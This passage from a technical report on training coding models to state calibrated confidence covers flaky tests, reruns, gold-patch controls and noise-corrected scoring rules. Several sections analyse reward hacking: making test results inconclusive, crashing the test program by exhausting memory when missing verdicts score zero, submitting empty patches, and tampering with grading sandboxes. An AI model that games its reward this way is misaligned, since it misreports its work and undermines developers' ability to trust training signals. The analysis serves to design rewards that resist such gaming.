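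Correctness is the better target if people will use the model's prediction to decide which patches to trust, though the test verdict is still the main source of data for learning it. How much the choice of target matters depends on the noise, and especially on how much the noise varies. In the clean SWE-bench Verified setup described earlier, intermittent failures affected about 0.04% of gradings on the working tasks, so the two targets are practically the same. They differ when a training set mixes well-maintained repositories with neglected ones.

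### Effects on the code

A model that can recognize what makes a run fail can also change its code to avoid those failures. A patch that starts new threads may expose timing problems in the tests, and a patch that adds a package may fail because the image holds only the packages the gold patch needs. As with the two leap-year fixes compared earlier, training can then favour the solution with fewer accidental failures, even if it is wrong more often.

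This is an inference, since no known study shows a coding model avoiding packages or concurrency because of test noise. The arithmetic models of Egashira and colleagues did, however, learn to avoid a format that their grading program rejected. The effect might be hard to see because many maintainers prefer patches without new packages anyway. A developer could look for it in tasks whose gold patch adds a package or a thread, by comparing how often the model does the same before and after training. A drop in that rate on unreliable machines but not on reliable ones would be good evidence.

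Changing the meaning of the stated confidence wouldn't remove this incentive. The incentive comes from the reward's verdict term, which gives the model a higher score for passing, and a plain pass-or-fail reward contains the same term.

### Asking for two numbers

As a compromise, the model could state two probabilities, one that its code is correct and one that the test run would pass a correct patch. For the chat patch, these should be 0.9 and 0.7. If g is zero, the probability of a pass is their product, 0.63, so a merge program and a human reviewer could each use the number they need.

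The pair is also more useful after a failure. Compare the chat patch with a date-library patch that has a 63% chance of being correct and a perfectly reliable run. Both pass 63% of the time. A failure means the date patch is wrong, but the chat patch still has a 73% chance of being correct (0.27 / 0.37), so the developer should rerun the tests before changing any code.

If the model predicts both the probability that its code is correct and the probability that correct code passes the test run, the two numbers are hard to grade separately. A pass or fail result on the model's patch can grade only their product, and 0.9 × 0.7 is the same as 0.7 × 0.9. A model scored on the product alone could attribute every failure to the test run, or none, without changing its score.

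The developer can use the gold patch to grade the second number. They run it in the same setup as the model's patch, record w = 1 for a pass and w = 0 for a failure, and compute the Brier score, which is the squared difference between w and the second number. One run per attempt is enough for training, because the score is lowest on average when the model states the gold patch's true pass rate. The model can't improve this score by writing a different patch. If the developer instead graded the second number by whether repeated runs of the model's own patch agreed, a patch that always failed would make the test run look reliable.

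As the Flipt patches showed, the gold patch can't reveal failures that affect only other solutions. The model then learns to state a second number near 1 and to include the risk of these failures in the first number, as it would with a single number.

Gültekin and colleagues propose something close to the second number for ordinary software testing: a calibrated probability that a test fails given the machine, operating system, browser and network conditions. Their data shows why those conditions matter. They collected 86 flaky tests of complete web applications, each of which had both passed and failed on the same code, and could identify a cause from the test code and log for only 42%. One test, on a cryptocurrency site, failed 44 times and passed three times while waiting for live price data. Without information about the state of the network, a coding model could do little better than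 predict the average failure rate for such a test.

A developer may not need the model to estimate that average, because the grading system can calculate it from its record of gold-patch runs. The simple rule that worked in Chromium suggests that such records are informative. The main reason to ask the model anyway would be to let it report doubts about the run separately, so that those doubts don't lower its confidence in the code. None of the confidence-training experiments described here has tested this.

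## Rerunning tests and discarding inconclusive runs

The simplest way for a grading system to respond to a suspicious failure is to rerun the tests, as Chromium does. Suppose a correct patch fails 5% of its grading runs by accident, and that these failures are independent. If the patch has to pass at least one of three runs, the system will reject it with probability 0.05³, or about 0.0001.

The same leniency helps patches that deserve to fail. A patch with a real race condition that fails 20% of its runs will pass at least one of three with a probability of 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Stricter rules catch more of these patches but also fail more correct ones:

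| Rule | Correct patch fails | Patch with the race passes | Average runs for the correct patch | Runs for a patch that always fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 5% | 80% | 1 | 1 |
| Any pass in three | 0.01% | 99.2% | 1.05 | 3 |
| Majority of three | 0.7% | 89.6% | 2.10 | 2 |
| All three pass | 14.3% | 51.2% | 2.85 | 1 |

The run counts assume that the program stops once further runs can't change the verdict. Accepting any pass therefore takes few runs for a strong model, about 1.25 per patch if 90% of its patches are correct and the rest always fail. If only half are correct, it takes about two. A majority rule takes about two runs in both cases.

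Requiring three passes suits a developer hunting for race conditions, but it nearly triples f. The choice between the other two rules depends on how many patches fail intermittently because of their own bugs. Accepting any pass gives fewer wrong verdicts if correct patches outnumber patches like the one with the race by more than about 13 to 1. Most collections of bug reports probably meet this condition, although one made up of server and threading tasks might not.

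One reason to prefer the majority rule anyway is that the model adapts during training to whatever the grading program accepts. With a single run, the best expected RLCR reward is 0.90 for the correct patch and 0.64 for the one with the race, so the model gains 0.26 by removing the race. That gain falls to less than 0.02 if any pass counts, but only to 0.18 under the majority rule.

Lucky passes also happen in practice. In their study of SWE-bench Pro, Ding and colleagues regraded 112 patches that the official grading had rejected, each for a different task. One Python patch passed one of nine runs under identical conditions and failed the other eight. The researchers suspect ordinary flakiness but didn't isolate the cause. Given enough reruns, a rule that accepts any pass would have accepted this patch.

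Some programs save time by rerunning only the tests that failed, which makes the rule more lenient. Suppose a patch makes three tests each fail half the time, independently of one another. A full run passes one time in eight, so at least one of three full runs passes 33% of the time. If each test has to pass only once in its own three attempts, the patch passes 67% of the time. Running a test alone also changes the test order. A victim passes when it runs alone, so a patch that corrupts shared state would go undetected, while a brittle test fails alone no matter how often the program reruns it.

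### Failures that survive a rerun

All these figures assume that accidents are independent, and many aren't. Suppose that 4 of the 5 percentage points come from hour-long outages and 1 from brief accidents. Three attempts in quick succession would still fail about 4% of correct patches. Waiting or moving the rerun to another machine helps with an outage but not with a package missing from the image.

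The effect of rerunning tests depended on the setup in two benchmarks that the Centre for Software Excellence checked. In the Centre's clean setup for SWE-bench Verified, nearly all the failures were persistent, so unlimited reruns could have raised the average pass rate by only 0.04 percentage points. FeatBench had many more intermittent failures. The Centre applied its repairs to FeatBench's original grading program and measured how many gold patches passed with and without a retry during the test run. The average pass rate was 87.71% over six runs without retries and 94.36% over five runs with them.

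Retries thus removed a little over half of the failures. The result almost matched the 95.19% the team reached by moving the same tasks to a better-managed platform, but it varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points compared with 0.9 on the new platform. Developers who can make such repairs should make them first and use reruns for the remaining failures.

Reruns are also a poor way to prove that a test is stable. A test that fails 1% of the time passes n runs in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ, so a developer needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once. The same test would meet the common standard of three clean runs 97% of the time.

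Few developers have the compute to run every task 299 times. If each run used as much container time as in Yan and colleagues' gold-patch and empty-patch checks, 299 runs would take roughly 4.5 to 10.5 container-hours per task, or 45,000 to 105,000 container-hours for a training set of 10,000 tasks.

### Controls before training

Running the tests on the gold patch and on an empty patch takes less effort and can help reveal the larger faults. The Centre for Software Excellence recommends testing a benchmark with both before running any model on it. Its empty-patch control is an agent that does nothing, so it also tests the scaffold and the step that extracts the patch.

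Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, published in July 2026, describes controls on a much larger scale. The company, which hosts environments for training agents, ran each gold patch through the full grading process in a new sandbox. It retried failures up to ten times to distinguish flaky tasks from broken ones, then made independent second passes to catch unstable tasks the first had missed. It also ran the tests several times without changing the code and dropped any task that was graded as solved. The excluded tasks remain available so others can check the decisions.

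| Collection | Tasks before validation | Tasks kept | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 1.2% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 2.5% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 14.8% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 52.5% |

These shares measure how many tasks failed some check, not how often a correct patch fails. For example, an empty patch could pass some of the tasks dropped from Multi-SWE. Still, the shares vary so much that a developer who had seen only R2E-Gym would badly underestimate how much cleaning another collection needs.

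The second passes matter because retries can hide instability. Suppose a task's gold patch passes only 30% of the time. If the task were kept whenever at least one of ten attempts passed, it would stay in the collection 97% of the time. If it then had to pass two further single runs, it would pass both only 9% of the time. Retrying a control until it passes helps identify tasks that are completely broken, but it doesn't show that the remaining tasks are reliable enough for training.

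Prime Intellect starts its controls in new sandboxes but grades a model's patch in the sandbox where the agent worked, so a leftover process or an altered package could affect the verdict without affecting the controls. The company plans to move grading to separate sandboxes, mainly to stop agents from tampering with it.

### Failures on the old code

Accidental failures can also corrupt a task while someone is building it. A fail-to-pass test must fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch. If an outage makes an unrelated test fail on the old code, and the test passes on the patched code after the outage ends, an automatic pipeline counts it as fixed by the patch.

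In *REAP*, Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta screens tests when it turns developers' requests to a coding assistant into benchmark tasks. A language model first removes tests that have no connection to the code change. The pipeline then runs each remaining test three times on the old code. Only the third run counts, because early runs often fail while the sandbox is still being set up. If the third run fails, the pipeline checks its log for known patterns such as sandbox errors and timeouts, and drops the test if it finds one.

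Suppose 20% of first runs and 1% of later runs fail by accident. Relying on the first run would admit 20% of unrelated tests, while relying on the third admits 1%, before the log check. Requiring all three runs to fail would reduce this to about 0.002% without any extra runs, and a test of a bug that always occurs would still qualify. The difference matters at Meta because most tasks have only one or two fail-to-pass tests, and if a task's only such test is unrelated to the change, an empty patch passes.

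### Controls during training

A task that passed its controls in June can fail in July because a website has closed or the grading machines are overloaded. Rerunning the gold patch alongside each group of attempts would reveal such failures. With eight attempts per task, this adds a ninth grading run but no agent work, which takes much more compute.

One extra run is weak evidence about a single task, but the runs from a whole training step can together reveal a problem with the system. If a step has 64 tasks and a gold patch normally fails 1% of the time, five or more failures would occur by chance about once in 2,000 steps. A developer who sees five should therefore suspect an outage and stop the update. Running empty patches in the same step would reveal whether the grading program has started to pass everything.

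After an outage, the developer should discard every verdict from the affected period, including the passes. Suppose the developer tests 100 patches, 60 of them correct, during an outage that makes half of all runs fail. About 30 correct patches pass, 30 correct patches fail because of the outage, and the 40 incorrect patches fail. Discarding only the failures would leave 30 passes, which would make it look as if the model never made a mistake.

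Neither control proves that another correct patch can pass, as the Flipt patches showed. Prime Intellect makes the same point about tests that require a particular error message or function name, which the original patch has by definition. Ding and colleagues recommend replaying previously accepted patches from several models whenever the grading setup changes. This takes machine time but no new human judgments, and it can't help with a task that no model has solved yet.

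### Dropping unstable tests or tasks

When a control keeps failing, a developer can remove the test or the whole task, or put either in *quarantine*, where it still runs but doesn't affect the reward until it has been stable for long enough. Meta's pipeline similarly ignores tests that engineers have disabled or that are known to be flaky.

Removing single tests rather than whole tasks didn't work well on FeatBench at first. Keeping only the tasks whose gold patches had passed five times left 112 of 156. To recover some of the rest, the researchers tried removing flaky pass-to-pass tests unrelated to the gold patch. This gave them 131 tasks, but new sources of instability appeared. The average pass rate over four runs was only 84.54%, and it varied widely between runs. The researchers were able to keep nearly all the tasks only after changing platforms.

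A removed test can no longer catch the bugs it was written for, so incorrect patches pass more often. Removing the whole task avoids this error but changes what the model practises on. The 56 tasks that Prime Intellect dropped from R2E-Gym were mostly from aiohttp and Tornado, two libraries for asynchronous network programming, with tests sensitive to timing or the network. A few dozen tasks hardly matter in a collection of 4,578. But if a developer applied the same rule to a larger and less stable collection, the model could get little feedback on its confidence in asynchronous code, which is hard to get right. Ding and colleagues similarly warn that when studies screen out unstable tasks, their results apply only to the stable ones.

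A quarantined task can be restored after repairs, but requiring only a few clean runs is too lenient. If the rule were five passing control runs in a row, 33% of tasks whose gold patch fails 20% of the time would return after their first five runs.

### Scoring a forecast only when there is a result

Some runs remain inconclusive after every rerun and control. The most developed example of handling them in training is *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), which trained coding agents to predict the results of their own commands. Before each action, the agent summarizes the situation in one sentence and predicts whether the check it is about to run will pass, fail or give no definite result, and whether the command will finish without an error. The agent also marks the forecast as one it trusts, or abstains from committing to it.

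A fixed program then reads the output. It scores the agent's decision only if the check passed or failed:

| Decision and result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Trusts a correct forecast, command finishes cleanly | +0.05 |
| Trusts a correct forecast, command ends with an error | 0 |
| Trusts a wrong forecast | −0.0625 |
| Abstains | −0.02 |
| Check gives no definite result | 0 |

If q is the chance that the forecast is right, trusting the forecast earns 0.05q − 0.0625(1 − q) on average when the command finishes cleanly. This is above zero when q exceeds 55.6%, and better than abstaining when q exceeds 37.8%. The small penalty for abstaining stops the agent from always abstaining.

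In the recorded attempts that the researchers used for initial training, only about 63% of the steps that ran a check produced a definite result. Scoring the inconclusive checks as failures would have made much of the feedback wrong for reasons unrelated to the agent's judgment.

During reinforcement learning, a 32-billion-parameter model's share of correct forecasts on conclusive steps rose from 44% to 69%. The model solved 57.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.0% for a matched model trained without forecasts. When the researchers used the agent's own forecast to judge whether it had solved the whole task, the forecast was right 73.2% of the time. Training with such a rule can therefore work, but no experiment compared it with other ways of scoring inconclusive checks, so the rule's contribution is unknown. The forecasts also mostly concern single commands, and they are yes-or-no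 statements instead of probabilities.

An agent can exploit this rule by making a result inconclusive whenever it likes, for instance by writing a test command that the program can't recognize. The researchers partly address this by never giving the positive reward for predicting "no result". But an inconclusive check still earns 0, while abstaining loses 0.02 and trusting a forecast with a 44% chance of being right loses 0.013 on average. An agent with poor forecasts would therefore do slightly better by hiding its results. This doesn't seem to have happened, since the share of steps with a scored forecast held steady during training. The reward for solving the task is much larger and usually requires readable test results, which probably outweighed the small gain from hiding them.

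### How discarding can bias the verdicts

Leaving out inconclusive runs is harmless only if correct and incorrect patches are equally likely to produce them. Let d₁ be the probability of discarding a run of a correct patch, and d₀ the probability for an incorrect one. If the remaining verdicts are accurate, the share of passes among them is

p(1 − d₁) / [p(1 − d₁) + (1 − p)(1 − d₀)]

This equals p when d₁ = d₀ and is too high when d₀ is larger, as it often is with timeouts. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of Terminal-Bench, reports that the benchmark still grades whatever an agent has produced when time runs out, and that only 11.8% of these attempts pass. Suppose 200 of 1,000 attempts run out of time and pass at that rate, while 60% of the other 800 pass. The true success rate is 50.4%, but a developer who drops the timeouts would train the model to predict 60%.

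Those timeouts happen while the agent is working, usually before it has finished. In grading, a slow machine can also make a correct patch time out, so neither counting all timeouts as failures nor discarding them is right. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patches are correct. The time limit stops 4% of the correct ones, and 50 of the 200 incorrect ones time out because of an endless loop. Counting all 82 timeouts as failures gives a pass rate of 76.8%, which is 3.2 points too low. Discarding them gives 83.7%, which is 3.7 points too high. The developer would do better to rerun the 82 patches with a longer limit, and count those that time out again as failures if the gold patch finishes normally on the same machine.

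The bias is worst for the patches that most need a warning. Suppose the model writes a loop that it correctly estimates has a 50% chance of never ending, in a patch that is otherwise correct. If the program discards every timeout, all the recorded verdicts for such patches are passes, so the model learns to state a confidence of 1 for code that hangs half the time.

Discarding too many runs can also leave results that cover only the easy conditions. In its analysis of why agents fail, *Benchmarks as Software* keeps passes, wrong answers and agent timeouts, and filters out other infrastructure errors. This separation is sensible, but it removed about 27% of the runs. If some agents crash their containers more often than others, their remaining results will look better than they should.

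### Recording a missing verdict as zero

A developer who correctly identifies which runs to discard can still damage training by assigning them the wrong reward. *Rollout Cards* (2026), which proposes a reporting standard for research on agents, includes an audit of how existing programs handle failed runs. One reward component in verl, an open-source reinforcement learning library, gives 0 when scoring times out, and RL-Factory has the same rule. MATPO gives 0 when a tool server or the model acting as judge fails. AgentBoard, an evaluation program, instead writes timeouts to an error file and leaves them out of the score.

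The effect of a zero depends on the reward. Under a plain pass-or-fail reward, a zero is the same as a failure, so an outage raises f. Under RLCR, it falls between a pass and a confident failure, so an overconfident model can gain from running out of time. The worst case is a confidence reward made up only of the Brier penalty, −(q − v)², which some developers might use to train the confidence statement separately from the code. Zero is then a perfect score, because the penalty is never positive.

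Suppose the model makes eight attempts and states a 0.7 probability of passing each time. Five pass and get a reward of −0.09, two fail and get −0.49, and one crashes the test program and gets 0. Under GRPO, each pass has an advantage of 0.49, each failure −1.71, and the crash 0.98, twice as much as a pass. An honest model with a 0.7 chance of passing gets an average reward of −0.21 when the tests produce a verdict, so it would get a higher reward by preventing every verdict, for example with a patch that uses up the container's memory.

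No other fixed number solves the problem. A low value such as −1 would punish the model for outages, and a value that is neutral for one patch would reward or penalize the model on another patch with a different p. The program should leave the run out of the update. *ClawGym II* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning with agents in remote sandboxes, excludes attempts with explicit sandbox failures, such as connection errors and failed starts, from both the policy update and the calculation of advantages.

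Both exclusions are necessary. If the program ignored the crashed attempt's text but kept its zero in the group average, the other seven attempts would have advantages of 0.49 and −1.71 instead of 0.63 and −1.58. In a group that lost several attempts, the advantages of the remaining ones would shift much further.

A lost grading run is easy to replace, because the patch and the stated confidence are already stored. An attempt that broke off while the agent was working is harder to replace. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering from such failures, has to restore the container's files and running programs to the same point as the model's conversation. Otherwise the agent continues in an environment that no longer matches what it has seen, which changes the meaning of the training example. If exact restoration isn't possible, the developer should restart the attempt from the beginning.

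A run should be excluded only on evidence that the model can't produce, such as a machine going offline or the gold patch failing when run alongside the model's patch. A missing verdict alone isn't enough. If the model's patch crashes the test program on two healthy machines where the gold patch passes, the crash should count as a result, with a verdict of zero and the usual penalty for the stated confidence.

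## Correcting the reward when the noise rate is known

Suppose that after all reruns and repairs, 5% of correct leap-year patches still fail by accident. A developer who knows this rate can't identify the accidental failures, but can adjust the rewards for passing and failing so that these failures don't change the average reward.

### Deriving the corrected score

Take any score S(q, v), and assume that incorrect patches never pass (g = 0). The developer needs a new penalty A after a pass and B after a failure. An incorrect patch always fails, so B has to be S(q, 0). A correct patch passes with probability 1 − f and fails with probability f, and its average penalty should be S(q, 1):

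(1 − f)A + f S(q, 0) = S(q, 1)

Solving for A gives the corrected score:

- after a pass, [S(q, 1) − f S(q, 0)] / (1 − f)
- after a failure, S(q, 0)

A patch that is correct with probability p then has an expected penalty of p S(q, 1) + (1 − p) S(q, 0), the same as if every verdict matched correctness. If S is strictly proper, the best confidence to state is p again, instead of (1 − f)p.

With the Brier score and f = 0.05, the penalties are:

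| Stated confidence | Pass, ordinary score | Pass, corrected score | Failure, both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.90 | 0.010 | −0.032 | 0.810 |
| 0.95 | 0.003 | −0.045 | 0.903 |
| 1.00 | 0 | −0.053 | 1.000 |

A negative penalty is a small bonus that makes up for the times when a correct patch, given the same confidence, fails by accident. For a patch with p = 0.95, stating 0.95 gives an average penalty of 0.0475 with the correction, while stating 0.9025, the best answer under the ordinary score, gives 0.0498.

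If incorrect patches sometimes pass, the same two conditions give

- after a pass, [(1 − g) S(q, 1) − f S(q, 0)] / (1 − f − g)
- after a failure, [(1 − f) S(q, 0) − g S(q, 1)] / (1 − f − g)

The denominator is zero when f + g = 1. Correct and incorrect patches then pass equally often, so the verdict gives no information about whether a patch is correct.

The formula works for rewards as well as penalties. Since v is 0 or 1, v² equals v, and the RLCR reward v − (q − v)² simplifies to 2qv − q². Its corrected version for g = 0 is

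2qv / (1 − f) − q²

At q = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the correction raises the reward for a pass from 0.99 to 1.085 and leaves the reward for a failure at −0.81. The expected reward is then p² − (q − p)², so both parts of the theorem by Damani and colleagues again hold for correctness.

### From noisy labels to noisy forecasts

The correction comes from research on classifiers. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) studied training data in which each class has its own rate of flipped labels. It proved that the general formula above gives an unbiased estimate of any bounded loss. On an artificial dataset, the paper's methods reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

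Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, applied the formula to scoring people's forecasts when the organiser never learns the true outcome and has only an unreliable report of it. If the report's error rates are known, a surrogate scoring rule gives each forecast the same expected score as it would get if scored against the true outcome.

Liu and Chen also estimate the error rates when they are unknown, using other forecasters' answers as the unreliable report. They measure how often one forecaster says yes, how often two both say yes to the same question, and how often three do. These three frequencies determine the error rates if the forecasters err independently and the organiser knows which outcome is more common overall. Liu, Wang and Chen tested the approach on 14 sets of human forecasts in the later journal version, *Surrogate Scoring Rules*.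 The surrogate scores reflected forecasters' true accuracy better than other scoring methods that don't need the true outcomes. *Replication Markets* (2020) compares surrogate scores with Brier scores on forecasts of whether artworks' prices would exceed a certain value.

Unlike forecasters who can't change the event they predict, a coding model writes the patch whose success it forecasts. Correcting the reward for noise therefore also has to preserve the model's incentive to write a good patch.

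### A shortcut that discourages hard attempts

A developer might try the simpler approach of replacing v with v/(1 − f) throughout the RLCR reward. A correct patch passes with probability 1 − f, so v/(1 − f) equals 1 on average for a correct patch and 0 for an incorrect one.

Writing u for v/(1 − f), the reward becomes

u − (q − u)² = 2qu − q² + (u − u²)

The first two terms are the corrected reward. The last one would vanish if u were 0 or 1, but after a pass u is slightly more than 1, and the term equals −f/(1 − f)². A pass has probability p(1 − f), so the expected reward is

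p² − (q − p)² − pf/(1 − f)

The extra term doesn't contain q, so the model still does best by stating q = p. But the term grows with p, so it penalizes the model more for writing patches that are more likely to be correct. A developer who checked only calibration would miss this problem.

At f = 0.05 the penalty is small. An honest model with a 3% chance of fixing a bug has an expected reward of −0.0007, and would do slightly better with a patch sure to fail. At the chat server's rate of f = 0.3, the penalty is 0.43p, so any patch with less than a 43% chance of being correct has a negative expected reward. A model that could fix an issue 40% of the time would earn more by submitting an empty patch with zero confidence. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. To avoid it, they require that a correct answer at the lowest confidence earn at least as much as a wrong one. The shortcut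 violates this condition, because at zero confidence a correct patch earns −f/(1 − f) on average and an incorrect one earns 0.

Liu and colleagues contrast their method with proxy scoring rules, which put an unbiased stand-in for the outcome directly into an ordinary score, much as the shortcut does. A leftover term that doesn't contain q is harmless when a person is forecasting the stock market, but for a coding model the developer should scale only the term 2qv.

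### Lowering a claim threshold

The reward for claiming success needs a different adjustment. With a threshold of 0.95, a claim earns 1 after a pass and −19 after a failure. At f = 0.06, claiming success then loses reward on average even when the patch is certain to be correct. A patch with p = 0.95 passes 0.94 × 0.95 = 89.3% of the time, so the developer should set the threshold for *passing* at 0.893. This makes the penalty 0.893 / 0.107, or about 8.3 times the gain.

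With the penalty lowered to 8.3, a claim breaks even at p = 0.95, as intended, and a patch that is certain to be correct earns 0.94 − 0.06 × 8.3 = 0.44 on average instead of −0.20. The lower penalty still discourages careless claims, because incorrect patches always fail here and accidental failures of correct patches add to the expected penalty.

Applying the general correction to the original reward gives the same ratio of 8.3 to 1, because it leaves the penalty at 19 and raises the reward for a pass to 2.28. With spurious passes, the adjusted threshold is (1 − f)t + g(1 − t). For t = 0.5, this is the adjusted weight that Natarajan and colleagues derive in their second method, which weights the two kinds of mistake differently instead of estimating the loss.

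### Correcting the number after training

A developer could also leave the reward unchanged. The model then learns to output a confidence of (1 − f)p, and the application divides it by 1 − f before showing it. At f = 0.05, an output of 0.9025 becomes 0.95.

For RLCR with g = 0, training on the corrected reward is almost the same as training on the ordinary reward. The corrected reward at confidence q equals the ordinary reward at confidence (1 − f)q, multiplied by 1/(1 − f)². GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes that constant, so the advantages are identical and the model only writes its confidence on a different scale.

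Dividing afterwards lets a developer who finds a better estimate of f apply it without retraining. But it assumes that the model has fully learned to account for the noise in the probabilities it states. After a short training run with the Brier score, the model may still state its noise-free estimate of 0.99, which division turns into an impossible 1.04. A noise-free estimate of 0.90 would become 0.947, which is also wrong but looks plausible.

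Correcting a model's probabilities after training is also harder when noise rates differ between repositories. If the model recognises the chat server, it outputs 0.63 for a patch with p = 0.9, and the application has to divide by 0.7. In a new repository, nobody knows how much noise the model's output allows for. A corrected reward can use each repository's own f during training, so the model outputs 0.9 in both cases and its users don't need to adjust it.

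### Corrections that normalization cancels

Experiments so far have corrected pass-or-fail rewards. In October 2025, Cai and colleagues tested two methods on mathematics problems. Their backward correction replaces the verdict v with (v − g)/(1 − f − g), which equals correctness on average. Their forward correction needs only f, and multiplies each attempt's update by f after a pass and by f − 1 after a failure. With f = 0.2, the multiplier for a correct attempt averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, so training works by making incorrect attempts less likely.

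Putting either quantity into ordinary GRPO has no effect. Suppose six of eight attempts pass, with f = 0.2 and g = 0.1. The backward correction changes the rewards from 1 and 0 to 1.29 and −0.14. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, each pass has an advantage of 0.58 and each failure one of −1.73, the same as without the correction. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the division by the group's standard deviation and use the corrected values directly.

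The first experiment flipped accurate verdicts at random, with f = 0.2 and g = 0.1. Both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to training with accurate verdicts. In a harder test, g was 0.2, and f was 0.05 for answers in some formats and 0.45 for answers in others. The same answer to the same problem always got the same verdict, so the errors were persistent. Before training, the model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, solved an average of 20.3% of problems across six benchmarks. Uncorrected training lowered this to 17.6%, while the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%.

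For real errors, they used a rule-based checker that sometimes rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form. A small language model rechecked a random sample of the rejected answers, and the share it accepted gave a running estimate of f. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over the same six benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Checker alone | Checker and rechecks | Rechecks used for forward correction |
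|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The gain over the checker alone is modest, at 1.4 to 2.4 points, but it appears with all four models. The cause is less clear. The backward method compares each attempt's corrected reward with the average of the others in its group, so the subtraction of g cancels, leaving the uncorrected reward, scaled up, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The forward correction amounts to subtracting a constant, which Cai and colleagues acknowledge has no effect on the average update in theory. It matters in practice, partly because a group in which all eight attempts fail now pushes the model away from them, whereas such a group has no effect in ordinary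 GRPO. The experiments are therefore better evidence that these training recipes work than that removing bias from the verdict produced the improvement.

In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) give a reason why scale alone could matter. They prove that noise lowers a model's final success rate, whereas Rad and colleagues' theory predicts only slower learning. The results probably differ because El Mansouri and colleagues include a fixed penalty for moving away from the original model. Noise weakens the reward but not this penalty, so training settles earlier. Their correction, which used error rates estimated from data, raised scores by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. The noise in those experiments came from reward models, which are trained to judge answers, rather than from flaky tests.

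### Does a confidence reward escape the cancellation?

The correction still has an effect after rewards are normalized within a group, as long as the attempts in the group state different confidences. It enlarges the term 2qv but leaves q² unchanged, so it changes the rewards by different amounts, which normalization can't undo.

Suppose all eight patches in a group are correct and f is 0.25. Four attempts state a confidence of 0.95 and four state 0.75, and one attempt in each set of four fails by accident. Under ordinary RLCR, the average advantage is −0.027 for the attempts at 0.95 and +0.027 for those at 0.75, so training favours the lower confidence. With the corrected reward, the averages are +0.030 and −0.030, so training favours the higher confidence, which is closer to the truth.

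If all eight attempts state 0.9, the group has only two different rewards, one for passes and one for failures. GRPO computes the same advantages whatever those two values are, so the correction has no effect. This could happen often, since Fan and colleagues found that written confidences cluster on a few values. The loss matters little, because a group with only one stated confidence couldn't teach the model to prefer one confidence over another.

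Even when the correction remains in effect, dividing by the standard deviation makes it inexact, because accidental failures change the standard deviation too. Subtracting the group average, according to Cai and colleagues' analysis, only multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/K for a group of K attempts, or 7/8 for eight. A developer who wants to keep the correction exact should subtract the average and divide by a fixed number. None of these experiments trained a model to state its confidence, so how well the corrected reward works in practice is unknown.

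### Estimating f

These corrections assume that the developer knows f. The developer can estimate it by running the gold patch repeatedly, but the estimate is imprecise when failures are rare. Ten clean runs on one task are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any f up to 26%. Pooling runs from many tasks makes the estimate more precise, but three failures in 300 independent runs still leave a range of about 0.2% to 2.9%. Pooling also hides differences between tasks. If the developer corrected the date library and the chat server using their average rate of 15%, the best confidence for a patch with p = 0.9 would be 1 in the date library and 0.74 in the chat server.

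Liu and Chen's idea of comparing several unreliable reports suggests a way to estimate f from the model's own patches. If incorrect patches never pass, every patch that passes once is correct, and f is the share of these that fail a second, independent run. Suppose 855 of 1,000 patches pass and 812 of those pass again. The other 43 fail the second run, so the estimate is 43/855, or about 5%. This method needs no gold patch, but it can't detect persistent failures, because a correct patch that always fails is never among the 855.

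Rechecking a sample of failures, as Cai and colleagues did, can find some spurious failures. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patches pass, and the developer regrades 40 of the 200 failures on a better machine with each patch's own packages installed. If four pass, about 20 of the 200 failures are probably spurious, and f is 20/820, or 2.4%. With only four cases, the plausible range for f is 0.7% to 5.6%.

Natarajan and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by tuning the error rates through cross-validation. That won't work for stated confidence if the verdicts used for tuning are just as noisy. A model trained with no correction predicts those verdicts best, so tuning would always choose f = 0.

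Correcting with an average rate works badly when failures depend on the patch. Suppose one correct patch in ten always fails because it needs a package that the image lacks. If the gold-patch control gives an estimate of f = 0, the developer corrects nothing. Knowing the true average of 10% wouldn't help much. Patches that need the package would still never pass, and a patch that doesn't need it and has a 0.9 chance of being correct would earn the most reward at a stated confidence of 1 instead of 0.9.

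### When the estimate is wrong

Estimates of the noise rate also go out of date. For example, a correction based on KAT-Coder-V2.5's early rate of corrupted grading results would have been wrong once the developers repaired their system.

If the developer sets the rate at f̂ while the true rate is f, and g is zero, the best confidence to state is p(1 − f)/(1 − f̂), up to a maximum of 1. Suppose f was 0.10 and repairs have reduced it to 0.02:

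| Rate used in the correction | Best confidence, p = 0.50 | Best confidence, p = 0.90 | Best confidence, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 0.02 (correct) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.10 (out of date) | 0.54 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

For a patch with p = 0.90, the outdated correction produces an error of 8 percentage points, compared with less than 2 without correction. The model also learns to claim certainty for every patch with p above 0.918. The outdated correction also sets claim thresholds too low. If a developer wanted 95% certainty and corrected for 10% noise, the model would make claims from p = 0.872 upwards.

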